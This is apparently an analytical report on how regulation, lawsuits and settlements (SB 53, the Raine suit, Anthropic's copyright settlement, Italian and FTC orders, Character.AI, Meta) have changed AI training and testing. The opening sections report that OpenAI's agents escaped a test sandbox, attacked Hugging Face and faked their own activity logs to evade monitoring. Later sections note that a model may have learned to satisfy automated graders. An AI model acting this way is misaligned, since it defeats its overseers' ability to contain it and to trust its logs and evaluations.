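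SB 53 also helps employees' warnings reach a company's leaders. Large developers must let staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents report serious dangers anonymously, and must give those who report monthly updates on any investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. However, someone who sets rewards may not qualify to use this process, and a quarterly summary would have been too slow to stop the July attack.

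### The attack that nobody had to report

California's law, then in its first year, did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only deception, and only in tests meant to elicit it, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking.

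A more important obstacle was that the attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody had shown damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception category is more debatable. More than two weeks after the official spoke, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring, but the state would also have to find that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI has since called for a stronger version of SB 53.

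Even if the law had applied, a confidential report might have done less good than OpenAI's public one. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start its own search two days later. California keeps incident reports out of public records, and from 2027 will publish only an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. New York's summaries start in 2028. If OpenAI had told only the state, Anthropic might have kept running the same flawed tests for months. Regulators have good reasons to keep security flaws secret while companies fix them, but they could quickly warn other developers about the type of failure without giving the details.

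### The European inquiry

The European Commission is asking questions that California's law didn't require OpenAI to answer. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the agent incidents as the first test of those powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said its requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

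By 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

The Commission's authority over these incidents is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the agents got out. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a reading that legal experts had questioned in October. The scope of the exemption matters for training objectives because developers choose most rewards before a model is released. If it covers all laboratory work, the Commission may have to wait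 until a model is on the market before asking why it learned to cheat.

OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their main changes to monitoring and training by the end of August, before the Commission sent its requests, so the inquiry can't have prompted them. The Commission could still use the inquiry to check whether the companies kept their promises. It can demand the new tests, the results for each later model, and the name of whoever decided a model's results were good enough to launch it.

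## What changed in ChatGPT's training after the self-harm lawsuits?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. Over the next nine months, OpenAI changed how it trains and tests ChatGPT for conversations about suicide, delusions and emotional dependence. The lawsuit can't explain all of these changes, because OpenAI had begun much of the work before the Raines sued. Journalists and state officials were also pressing for changes, while some users wanted the old ChatGPT back.

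| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's head of safety systems tells staff about work to protect vulnerable users |
| 4 August | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks and says over 90 doctors are helping with its tests |
| 7 August | OpenAI publishes its safety report on GPT-5, which uses multi-turn tests |
| 26 August | The Raines sue, and OpenAI publishes a post about its safeguards |
| 2 September | OpenAI announces a 120-day plan; parental controls follow that month |
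| 3 October | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model |
| 22 October | The Raines amend their complaint |
| 27 October | OpenAI publishes results for the update and amends its Model Spec |
| 18 December | OpenAI adds principles for under-18s to the Model Spec |
| 3 February 2026 | A judge coordinates twelve California cases, including the Raines' |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
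| 14 May 2026 | OpenAI announces training for risks that build up over long or separate conversations |

### Work that began before the suit

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond supportively. OpenAI began addressing delusions and emotional dependence later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, presented his team's work for vulnerable users to colleagues in June 2025. On 4 August, OpenAI admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also said that more than 90 doctors had helped write rubrics, or scoring guides, for complex conversations.

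Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a new reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

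OpenAI ties this change to a reward more directly than any other in this period, and it came almost three weeks before the Raines sued. The system card presents it as a follow-up to the sycophantic update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. It also mentions research on emotional dependency and mental distress, and OpenAI expected to publish more on that research soon.

### Single-turn and multi-turn tests

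OpenAI's older safety test consisted of straightforward requests for forbidden content. By August 2025 the company's recent models scored almost perfectly on it, and OpenAI said the test no longer gave a useful signal. OpenAI therefore built a harder, multi-turn set called Production Benchmarks. A multi-turn test uses a conversation with several exchanges, which is closer to how people use a chatbot than a single message and answer.

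OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm in the older test. In the new test, which uses harder conversations, it scored 84.9% on those about a user's intention to self-harm and 73.5% on those about instructions for self-harm. It therefore gave an unsafe answer in about a quarter of the conversations about instructions.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* uses these scores to argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. The drop is good evidence that the old test missed something important, but it can't show how much conversation length contributed, because OpenAI also chose difficult conversations for the new test. A cleaner experiment would compare the model's responses to the same request made in the first message and again in the fiftieth.

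OpenAI did acknowledge, in a post on the day the Raines sued, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation goes on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first, then break its own rules many messages later. The Raines say in their complaint that OpenAI admitted this only after the lawsuit had exposed its testing. That is hard to reconcile with their own source for the 73.5% score, a system card that OpenAI published on 7 August. Still, few parents read system cards, and OpenAI's plain explanation of the weakness came in the post that day.

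### From the complaint to the October update

In their original complaint, the Raines mainly asked OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent and controls for minors, and automatically end conversations when someone discussed methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*.

In a post that day, OpenAI promised parental controls, easier access to emergency services and better safeguards in long conversations. The company had planned to publish more after its next major update, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. The suit, the press coverage or both therefore brought the announcement forward. OpenAI also wrote that it was already working on an update to GPT-5 that would help calm people who were losing touch with reality. It updated the default model 38 days later,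 on 3 October, partly to improve how it handled delusions.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the 120 days to 31 December. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detected acute distress. OpenAI would also start sending some sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently. This rerouting can protect a GPT-4o user without changing how GPT-4o behaves.

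OpenAI partly met the Raines' first two demands. It introduced parental controls, but teenagers can use ChatGPT without them. It also began rolling out a model that identifies minors by predicting users' ages. When the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version. Adults who get that version by mistake can verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

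OpenAI did not adopt the third demand, which would have changed the model's behaviour most directly. It trains ChatGPT to keep talking to a person in crisis, calm them and direct them to help. The plaintiffs argue in their amended complaint that OpenAI should restore an earlier rule of refusing to discuss self-harm, and they call the other measures "cosmetic changes". A refusal rule would be easier to test, but it might also cut off someone who had told nobody else. The plaintiffs' criticism of the parental controls is weaker. They say the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm, but OpenAI had announced such alerts in September, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries described them in November.

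OpenAI also consulted more experts after the suit. It counted just over 90 doctors working on mental health in early September and more than 170 clinicians by late October. The suit may have led OpenAI to put more resources into work it had already begun, though it may also have planned the expansion earlier.

### The results of 27 October

OpenAI reported large improvements from the October update. The automated scores in the table compare the updated model with the GPT-5 model of 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

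| Area | Automated score, August to October | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% | 80% |

The automated scores come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, not from ordinary use. The clinicians compared 677, 630 and 507 cases respectively, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

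The way OpenAI built the tests exaggerates some of the gains. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the mental health and emotional reliance tests did not exist when the August model launched. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, then ran the August model on them. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of conversations. If a tester keeps only the conversations that the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, since the August model passed some of the conversations, but it would have lowered that model's score.

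The clinicians' judgements suggest a smaller improvement than the automated tests do. In the automated mental health test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%. The clinicians found a reduction of 39%, even though they compared the update with an older model. The gap is similar for emotional reliance and much smaller for self-harm. Language models graded the automated tests, and OpenAI used the same taxonomies to guide training, so the new model may have learned to meet the graders' criteria better than the clinicians'.

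OpenAI had also announced in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If this figure and the clinicians' 39% measured the same thing, the October update would have removed less than a fifth of the remaining poor answers. This is a rough estimate because the two figures probably come from different conversations.

It is also unclear what the model had to do to pass. The announcement describes the 92% as the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour. The addendum gives almost the same figure for answers that avoided forbidden content, which is a lower standard because an answer can avoid encouraging a delusion without helping the person.

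The addendum's self-harm scores are more useful for judging the lawsuit's effect, because they can be compared with GPT-4o's earlier scores on the same benchmark. On conversations about instructions, GPT-4o scored 73.5%, the August model 80.5% and the October model 89.0%, so almost half of the improvement came before the Raines sued. On conversations about intent, the scores were 84.9%, 87.4% and 93.3%, so about 30% of the improvement came before the suit. These comparisons assume OpenAI did not change the test between publications.

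The October model still gave an unsafe answer in 11% of the difficult conversations about instructions. Further progress is important because many people are involved. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. These additions may outlast the October update, because OpenAI has to repeat the tests each time it trains a replacement model.

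### Changes to the Model Spec

OpenAI also amended the Model Spec on 27 October. The new text tells the model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, respond safely to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Five days earlier, *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the Raines' side, had complained that the guidelines in force when Adam died were still unchanged.

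On 3 October, OpenAI released the model whose behaviour the amendment describes. The plaintiffs filed their complaint on 22 October, so it can't have influenced that model, though they might have influenced when OpenAI published the new wording. OpenAI presented the amendment as a clearer statement of longstanding goals.

The principles for under-18s followed in December, within the 120-day plan. Under them, the model should put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 first, even when this conflicts with other goals. It should also encourage offline relationships, avoid treating teenagers as either small children or adults, and be clear about what they can expect from it. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI said the principles had guided its earlier protections for teenagers, so here too some of the practice came before the published rule.

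### What outsiders found

Independent tests in autumn 2025 broadly supported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told The New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the condition. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had previously worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

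By contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that the GPT-5 launched in August gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o in its tests, especially on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, Landymore reports in Futurism. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer where earlier models would have refused. Such answers could help someone in distress but do badly in a test that asks directly for harmful material. The finding is about the August launch, so it doesn't contradict the October results.

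### Pressure to make ChatGPT warmer

Many users liked GPT-4o's manner and protested when OpenAI removed the model at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days, Altman promised to keep it for paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users later objected to the newer models' safeguards, including those that discouraged close relationships with the chatbot.

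On 14 October, less than two weeks after the safety update, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He said the company had since reduced the serious problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He added that a new version would behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

That month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all OpenAI employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo listed goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users before the end of the year.

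The memo shows why a lawsuit can get less of a team's attention than a growth target. The 5% goal had a deadline about two months away, and staff could check their progress every morning. The Raines' claim had no trial date that month to give the team a comparable number to work towards. The memo does not prove that anyone increased the weight on user approval, since a company can also gain users through new features or advertising. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that feedback from GPT-4o's fans "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, and it has not said the same about any lawsuit.

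GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for more than five months after the Raines sued. OpenAI (2026) announced its retirement on 29 January, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creativity people had missed. The announcement does not mention litigation. It came one day before the hearing on whether to coordinate the California cases, which may be a coincidence. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to limit its legal exposure, it could have withdrawn the model in September, when it was already moving some sensitive conversations away from it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that other developers could still build products on GPT-4o after February.

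In the retirement announcement, OpenAI also promised fewer "unnecessary refusals" and "preachy responses". Both can be faults, but a training team that reduces them has to avoid weakening the cautious answers the model had just been trained to give in the October update.

### Long conversations in 2026

OpenAI claimed in October that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

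In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes to the company's policies and training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when interpreting a later request that might seem harmless by itself. For serious risks that emerge across separate conversations, another model now writes short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT can use for a limited time.

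OpenAI says safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates. Since the new long-conversation rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier one was at most two-thirds if the 50% is a relative increase, or at most half if it means percentage points. The May test must therefore have been much harder than the one on which OpenAI had reported 95%, or have covered a different kind of failure.

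In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the safety summaries. Product teams have little reason to resist a safeguard that most people never notice, because it doesn't lower user approval as a more cautious personality might.

One newer lawsuit concerns conversations after the October update but before the May announcement. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his family's allegation that he expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. No court has tested the claim, and one case can't show how often the newer models fail. The case raises the question of whether OpenAI's system had recognised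 him as a minor, which would have activated the teenage safeguards. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit in October 2026, so it can't have prompted the May changes.

### Did the suit cause the changes?

OpenAI and the Raines both have reasons to deny that the lawsuit improved ChatGPT's training. In a February 2026 post about how it would handle the cases, OpenAI wrote that it would remain focused on improving its technology "independent of any litigation." That was a promise about the future, so it is little evidence of why the company acted in 2025. Crediting the lawsuit with a safety improvement would also help the plaintiffs argue that the old version was defective. The Raines call the changes public relations. By their account, the suit prompted OpenAI to act but did not lead it to fix the model.

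Several changes began before the suit, so it can't have prompted them. OpenAI had introduced the sycophancy reward and multi-turn tests before 26 August, and was already working on the update for delusions. It had also begun research on safety across separate conversations, since it mentioned that research in its post that day. The suit could still have affected how quickly OpenAI finished this work and how many people it assigned to it, since executives can move staff off a project within months if their priorities change.

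The evidence that the suit influenced OpenAI is stronger for parental controls. OpenAI's 4 August post on its plans for healthier use of ChatGPT did not mention them. On the day of the suit, OpenAI promised them "soon", and a week later it committed to releasing them within the next month. OpenAI says it had started building tools for families earlier in the year, so the lawsuit probably did more to speed up the release than to prompt the idea. These controls mainly change the product around the model, which a company can do faster than it can change a training objective.

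Something evidently sped OpenAI up in late August, but it is hard to separate the lawsuit's effect from that of other pressures at the time. On 25 August, California's attorney general and 44 others warned OpenAI and eleven other companies that they would hold the companies accountable for AI products that exposed children to harmful content. California's legislature was considering a bill that would require companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Journalists were also reporting on people who had become delusional while using ChatGPT, and The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. The lawsuit generated much of the later coverage, so any effect of the press could partly be an effect of the suit. The eight state suits that Bernard and Hendrix describe came more than a year later, so they can't explain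 any of these changes.

Meta quickly retrained its chatbots after the Reuters leak, which suggests that public embarrassment can produce a similar response without a lawsuit. But politicians were also pressing Meta, so it's unclear how much of the response was due to the press and how much to political pressure.

The most plausible reading is that the Raines' suit sped up and expanded work OpenAI had already started, and made the company explain it publicly sooner. The growth in the number of clinicians and the share of the self-harm improvement that came after August both fit this reading, but they would also fit if OpenAI had planned the same schedule all along. There is little evidence that the suit changed what OpenAI wanted its models to learn, and none about whether it changed how much weight training gave to user approval.

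Internal records could settle more of this. Lawyers could compare the staffing, computing budget and launch requirements for Heidecke's work just before and after 26 August, and look for messages that cite the lawsuit as a reason. They could also ask whether anyone changed a reward after the Code Orange memo. The Superior Court of California paused the twelve cases in February 2026 but required both sides to keep negotiating over inadequate answers to existing requests for evidence.

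By December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argued that it is a service, which would free the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. If the court agreed, the families would depend more on proving negligence, so records of what OpenAI's staff knew about long conversations, and when, would matter even more.

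## What have fines, settlements and government orders changed?

It is hard to tell what the Raines' suit changed at OpenAI, partly because no court had ordered the company to change anything. A fine, settlement or government order usually specifies what a company must pay, delete, build or stop, so outsiders can compare these requirements with what it did. The table sorts ten cases by the kind of change involved. An output filter is software that checks a model's answer and can block it, without altering what the model has learned.

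| Case | Main type of change | What the company did or has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Book authors and Anthropic, 2024–26 | Training data | Pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated files |
| Music publishers and Anthropic, 2025 | Limits on output | Keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics |
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023–26 | Product access, training data | Ask users' ages and let people opt out of training |
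| Italy and Replika, 2023–25 | Product access | Keep minors out |
| US deletion orders, 2021–23 | Training data, trained models | Delete models built on improperly obtained data |
| Families and Character.AI, 2024–26 | Product access, some training | Build a separate model for teenagers, then end their open-ended chats |
| State attorneys general and Meta, 2026 | Product access, paperwork | Limit teenagers' use, estimate ages, submit to audits |
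| New Mexico and Meta, 2026 | Product access, limits on output | Limit teenagers' use, bar romantic chatbot conversations with minors |
| California's companion-chatbot law, 2026 | Paperwork, notices | Publish a suicide protocol and remind minors to take breaks |
| US Commerce Department and Anthropic, 2026 | Product access | Withdraw two models for under three weeks |

None of the published terms mentions a reward signal or its weight. Some could still affect training, because a company that has to prevent a certain answer may train its model not to give it.

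### Pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over the millions of pirated books it had downloaded. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup held that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally, but that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a central library.

Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, agreeing to pay about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books and to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reports that a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

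American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work copied, so Anthropic could estimate its exposure before trial. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The maximum for the books in the settlement would have been about $72 billion. Anthropic said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle and possible damages of more than $1 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that the law firm Edelson reposted. At $150,000 each, about 6.7 million works would reach that sum. The total depended on how many books Anthropic had copied, and the authors didn't need to show that Claude had ever repeated a line from one.

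The settlement therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason to check where its data comes from, but no reason to change what it rewards in training. Its terms don't require the company to retrain models already trained on the books. Anthropic's lawyer said the deal "simply resolves narrow claims about how certain materials were obtained", according to the news agency BSS.

Anthropic had begun to change its methods before the authors sued. According to Alsup's June 2025 ruling, the company started buying and scanning millions of printed books in 2024, after becoming "not so gung ho" about pirated ones "for legal reasons". This is some of the clearest evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit changed the inputs to training at a leading developer. The legal question was unusually easy to pass on to engineers, because they only had to check whether the company had bought a book, not interpret a standard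 of care. A lawful alternative was also cheap. If a printed copy cost $30 to buy and scan, the 482,460 books would have cost about $14.5 million, or about 1% of the settlement.

### Measures against reproducing protected text

Other copyright suits concern what a model writes. Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement under which Anthropic would keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and respond when the publishers reported a failure. The agreement mainly stopped Anthropic from quietly weakening safeguards it had already built. It also let the publishers report failures without filing a new lawsuit each time.

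OpenAI has described its measures in more detail. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT repeating articles almost word for word. OpenAI responded that such "regurgitation" was a rare bug it was working to eliminate. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio. It also built filters to block music and instructed an early version of the voice feature not to sing at all.

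Copyright concerns therefore led OpenAI to change its training, filters and instructions. The report doesn't attribute any of these changes to a lawsuit, but the risk of one is probably why OpenAI stopped its voice assistant from singing. OpenAI also had reason to stay on good terms with the publishers whose work it licensed. It didn't publish how much weight it gave these refusals in training.

### Was copyright treated more strictly than self-harm?

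The Raines contrast these measures with how OpenAI handled suicide. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users a space to feel heard, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed content". The model then only had to "take extra care in risky situations" and try to prevent immediate danger to people. The Raines argue that ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted material outright.

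The February 2025 Model Spec partly supports the Raines. It lists respect for creators' rights among its restrictions on content, next to privacy and dangerous information, and covers self-harm in a separate section on risky situations. The Raines quote wording from that section's headings. But the section has a rule headed "Do not encourage self-harm", which their summary of the February change leaves out. The rules on creators' rights and encouraging self-harm are both in a chapter of limits that users and outside developers generally can't override.

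The copyright rule is also less absolute than the Raines suggest. In the spec's example, a user asks for a song's lyrics, and the model declines to give the full text but offers other help, such as a summary. The model can discuss a protected work at length if it doesn't reproduce too much of it. The spec similarly allows conversation about suicide but forbids encouraging it. The Raines are right that OpenAI used softer language about suicide, but the spec didn't permit the kind of answers they say Adam received.

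Legal cost could explain some of the difference in tone. A copyright owner can claim a fixed sum for each work without proving a loss, while a bereaved family has to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death. OpenAI was already defending several large copyright suits when it wrote the February 2025 spec, and the first wrongful-death suit against it came six months later.

The two problems also call for different responses. A user loses little if a model declines to recite a song, but someone who is suicidal may be left without help if it refuses to talk. A developer can find copied text by comparing an answer with a database, but has to judge a user's state of mind to recognise a veiled request about suicide. Even without lawsuits, a company would have good reason to write a simple rule for lyrics and a more complicated one for people in crisis.

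Public domain works help separate these explanations. A model can recite a Shakespeare sonnet as mechanically as a recent song, and a filter could detect either, but OpenAI restricts only the song. The law clearly explains why the copyright rule exists and where its limits are, but that doesn't show that OpenAI weakened its self-harm rule because the legal cost was low. To show that copyright got stricter treatment in practice, the Raines would need to compare how often GPT-4o reproduced protected text with how often it gave unsafe answers about self-harm, using equally difficult requests. The model's training records would be better evidence, since they would show which refusals OpenAI rewarded and by how much.

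### Privacy fines in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask new users their age.

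OpenAI met enough of the conditions to reopen on 28 April. It also introduced a setting that let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training. It didn't fully meet a demand to let people correct false statements about themselves. It said correction was technically impossible at the time and offered to erase the information instead. Staff could add an age question or an opt-out form within weeks, but they couldn't reliably edit one fact in a trained model.

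In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not being open about it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. Losing the Italian market had led OpenAI to make its main changes within a month, more than 18 months before the fine, so the fine can't have prompted them.

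In February 2023 the Garante also ordered Luka, which owns the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a proper legal basis and for lacking effective age checks, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

Luka also blocked erotic roleplay in February 2023, which upset many users, and restored it the next month for people who had joined before the change. The timing is weak evidence that the Italian order caused the block, because the order didn't ask for a ban on adult content and Luka had other reasons to reconsider it. If the order did cause the block, a privacy regulator changed the chatbot's behaviour for users worldwide.

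### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than the Garante by making companies delete trained models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, though it paid no fine. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms derived from data collected from children without their parents' consent. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models and barred it from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

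A deletion order destroys a training team's own work, unlike a fine that comes out of somebody else's budget, so researchers have a direct interest in asking where their data came from. However, the Everalbum and Rite Aid orders concerned specialised systems, and a frontier model is much more expensive to replace. If a small part of its training data turned out to be unlawful, a judge might think it excessive to destroy the whole model. Anthropic's settlement with authors was milder, requiring the company to destroy the files but not the models.

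Deletion orders also depend on how a company obtained its data. WW had to destroy its algorithms because of how it had collected children's information, regardless of what advice the algorithms gave. A developer that trained a flattering chatbot entirely on lawfully obtained data would not face this kind of order.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with one of the characters. That December, after families in Texas had also sued, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, designed to avoid romantic and other sensitive content. This is one of the few cases in which a company changed a model in response to lawsuits, although Character.AI also added filters and didn't publish how it trained the new model.

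In October 2025 Character.AI went further and announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. It mentioned questions from regulators and recent news reports. California had just passed its companion-chatbot law, and the day before the announcement US senators had introduced a bill to ban such companions for minors. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot check any promises about training that the settlement may contain.

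The ban removed a large source of legal exposure without requiring the company to work out how a chatbot should talk to a lonely 14-year-old. The chief executive said minors made up less than 10% of users, so the company lost fairly little business. Excluding minors protects them if the age checks work, but it gives the training team no new reason to make the model safer for the adults who continued to use it.

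### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

Meta's settlement with state attorneys general is the largest of these cases, but it does little about chatbots. It mostly concerns Facebook and Instagram. It sets a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, blocks access between midnight and 6 a.m., hides like counts and mutes notifications during school hours. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Fortune that the settlement lacks the "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" that his state had won in court (Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

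Only part of the $18 billion headline figure for Meta's settlement is guaranteed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) counts $12 billion in guaranteed payments. About $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. If Meta paid the guaranteed sum evenly over ten years, each year's payment would be less than two days of its current advertising revenue.

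Meta has to let teenagers switch to a chronological feed, but it can keep recommending posts by default. It therefore doesn't have to change what the default feed is designed to optimize, which is like letting a chatbot developer keep the same reward weights.

One part of the settlement does set a target for a trained system. Within a year, Meta has to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, and meet accuracy thresholds. These thresholds work like the pass mark in an engineer's evaluation, except that outsiders negotiated them. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* explains that the attorneys general also had to release certain children's privacy claims over the data Meta needs to detect users under 13. Meta's commitment to build the detection model depended on that release, so the states reduced Meta's legal risk from using the data in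 order to get the model built.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, points out that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never see the evidence.

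### What a New Mexico judge ordered and refused

Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that in New Mexico's case against Meta, Torrez persuaded a judge in November 2025 to make the company produce records about its chatbots. This was less than three months after Reuters published Meta's rules allowing "sensual" chats with children. The following March, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered changes to Meta's products and added a $567 million fund, bringing the total to $942 million (New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026)).

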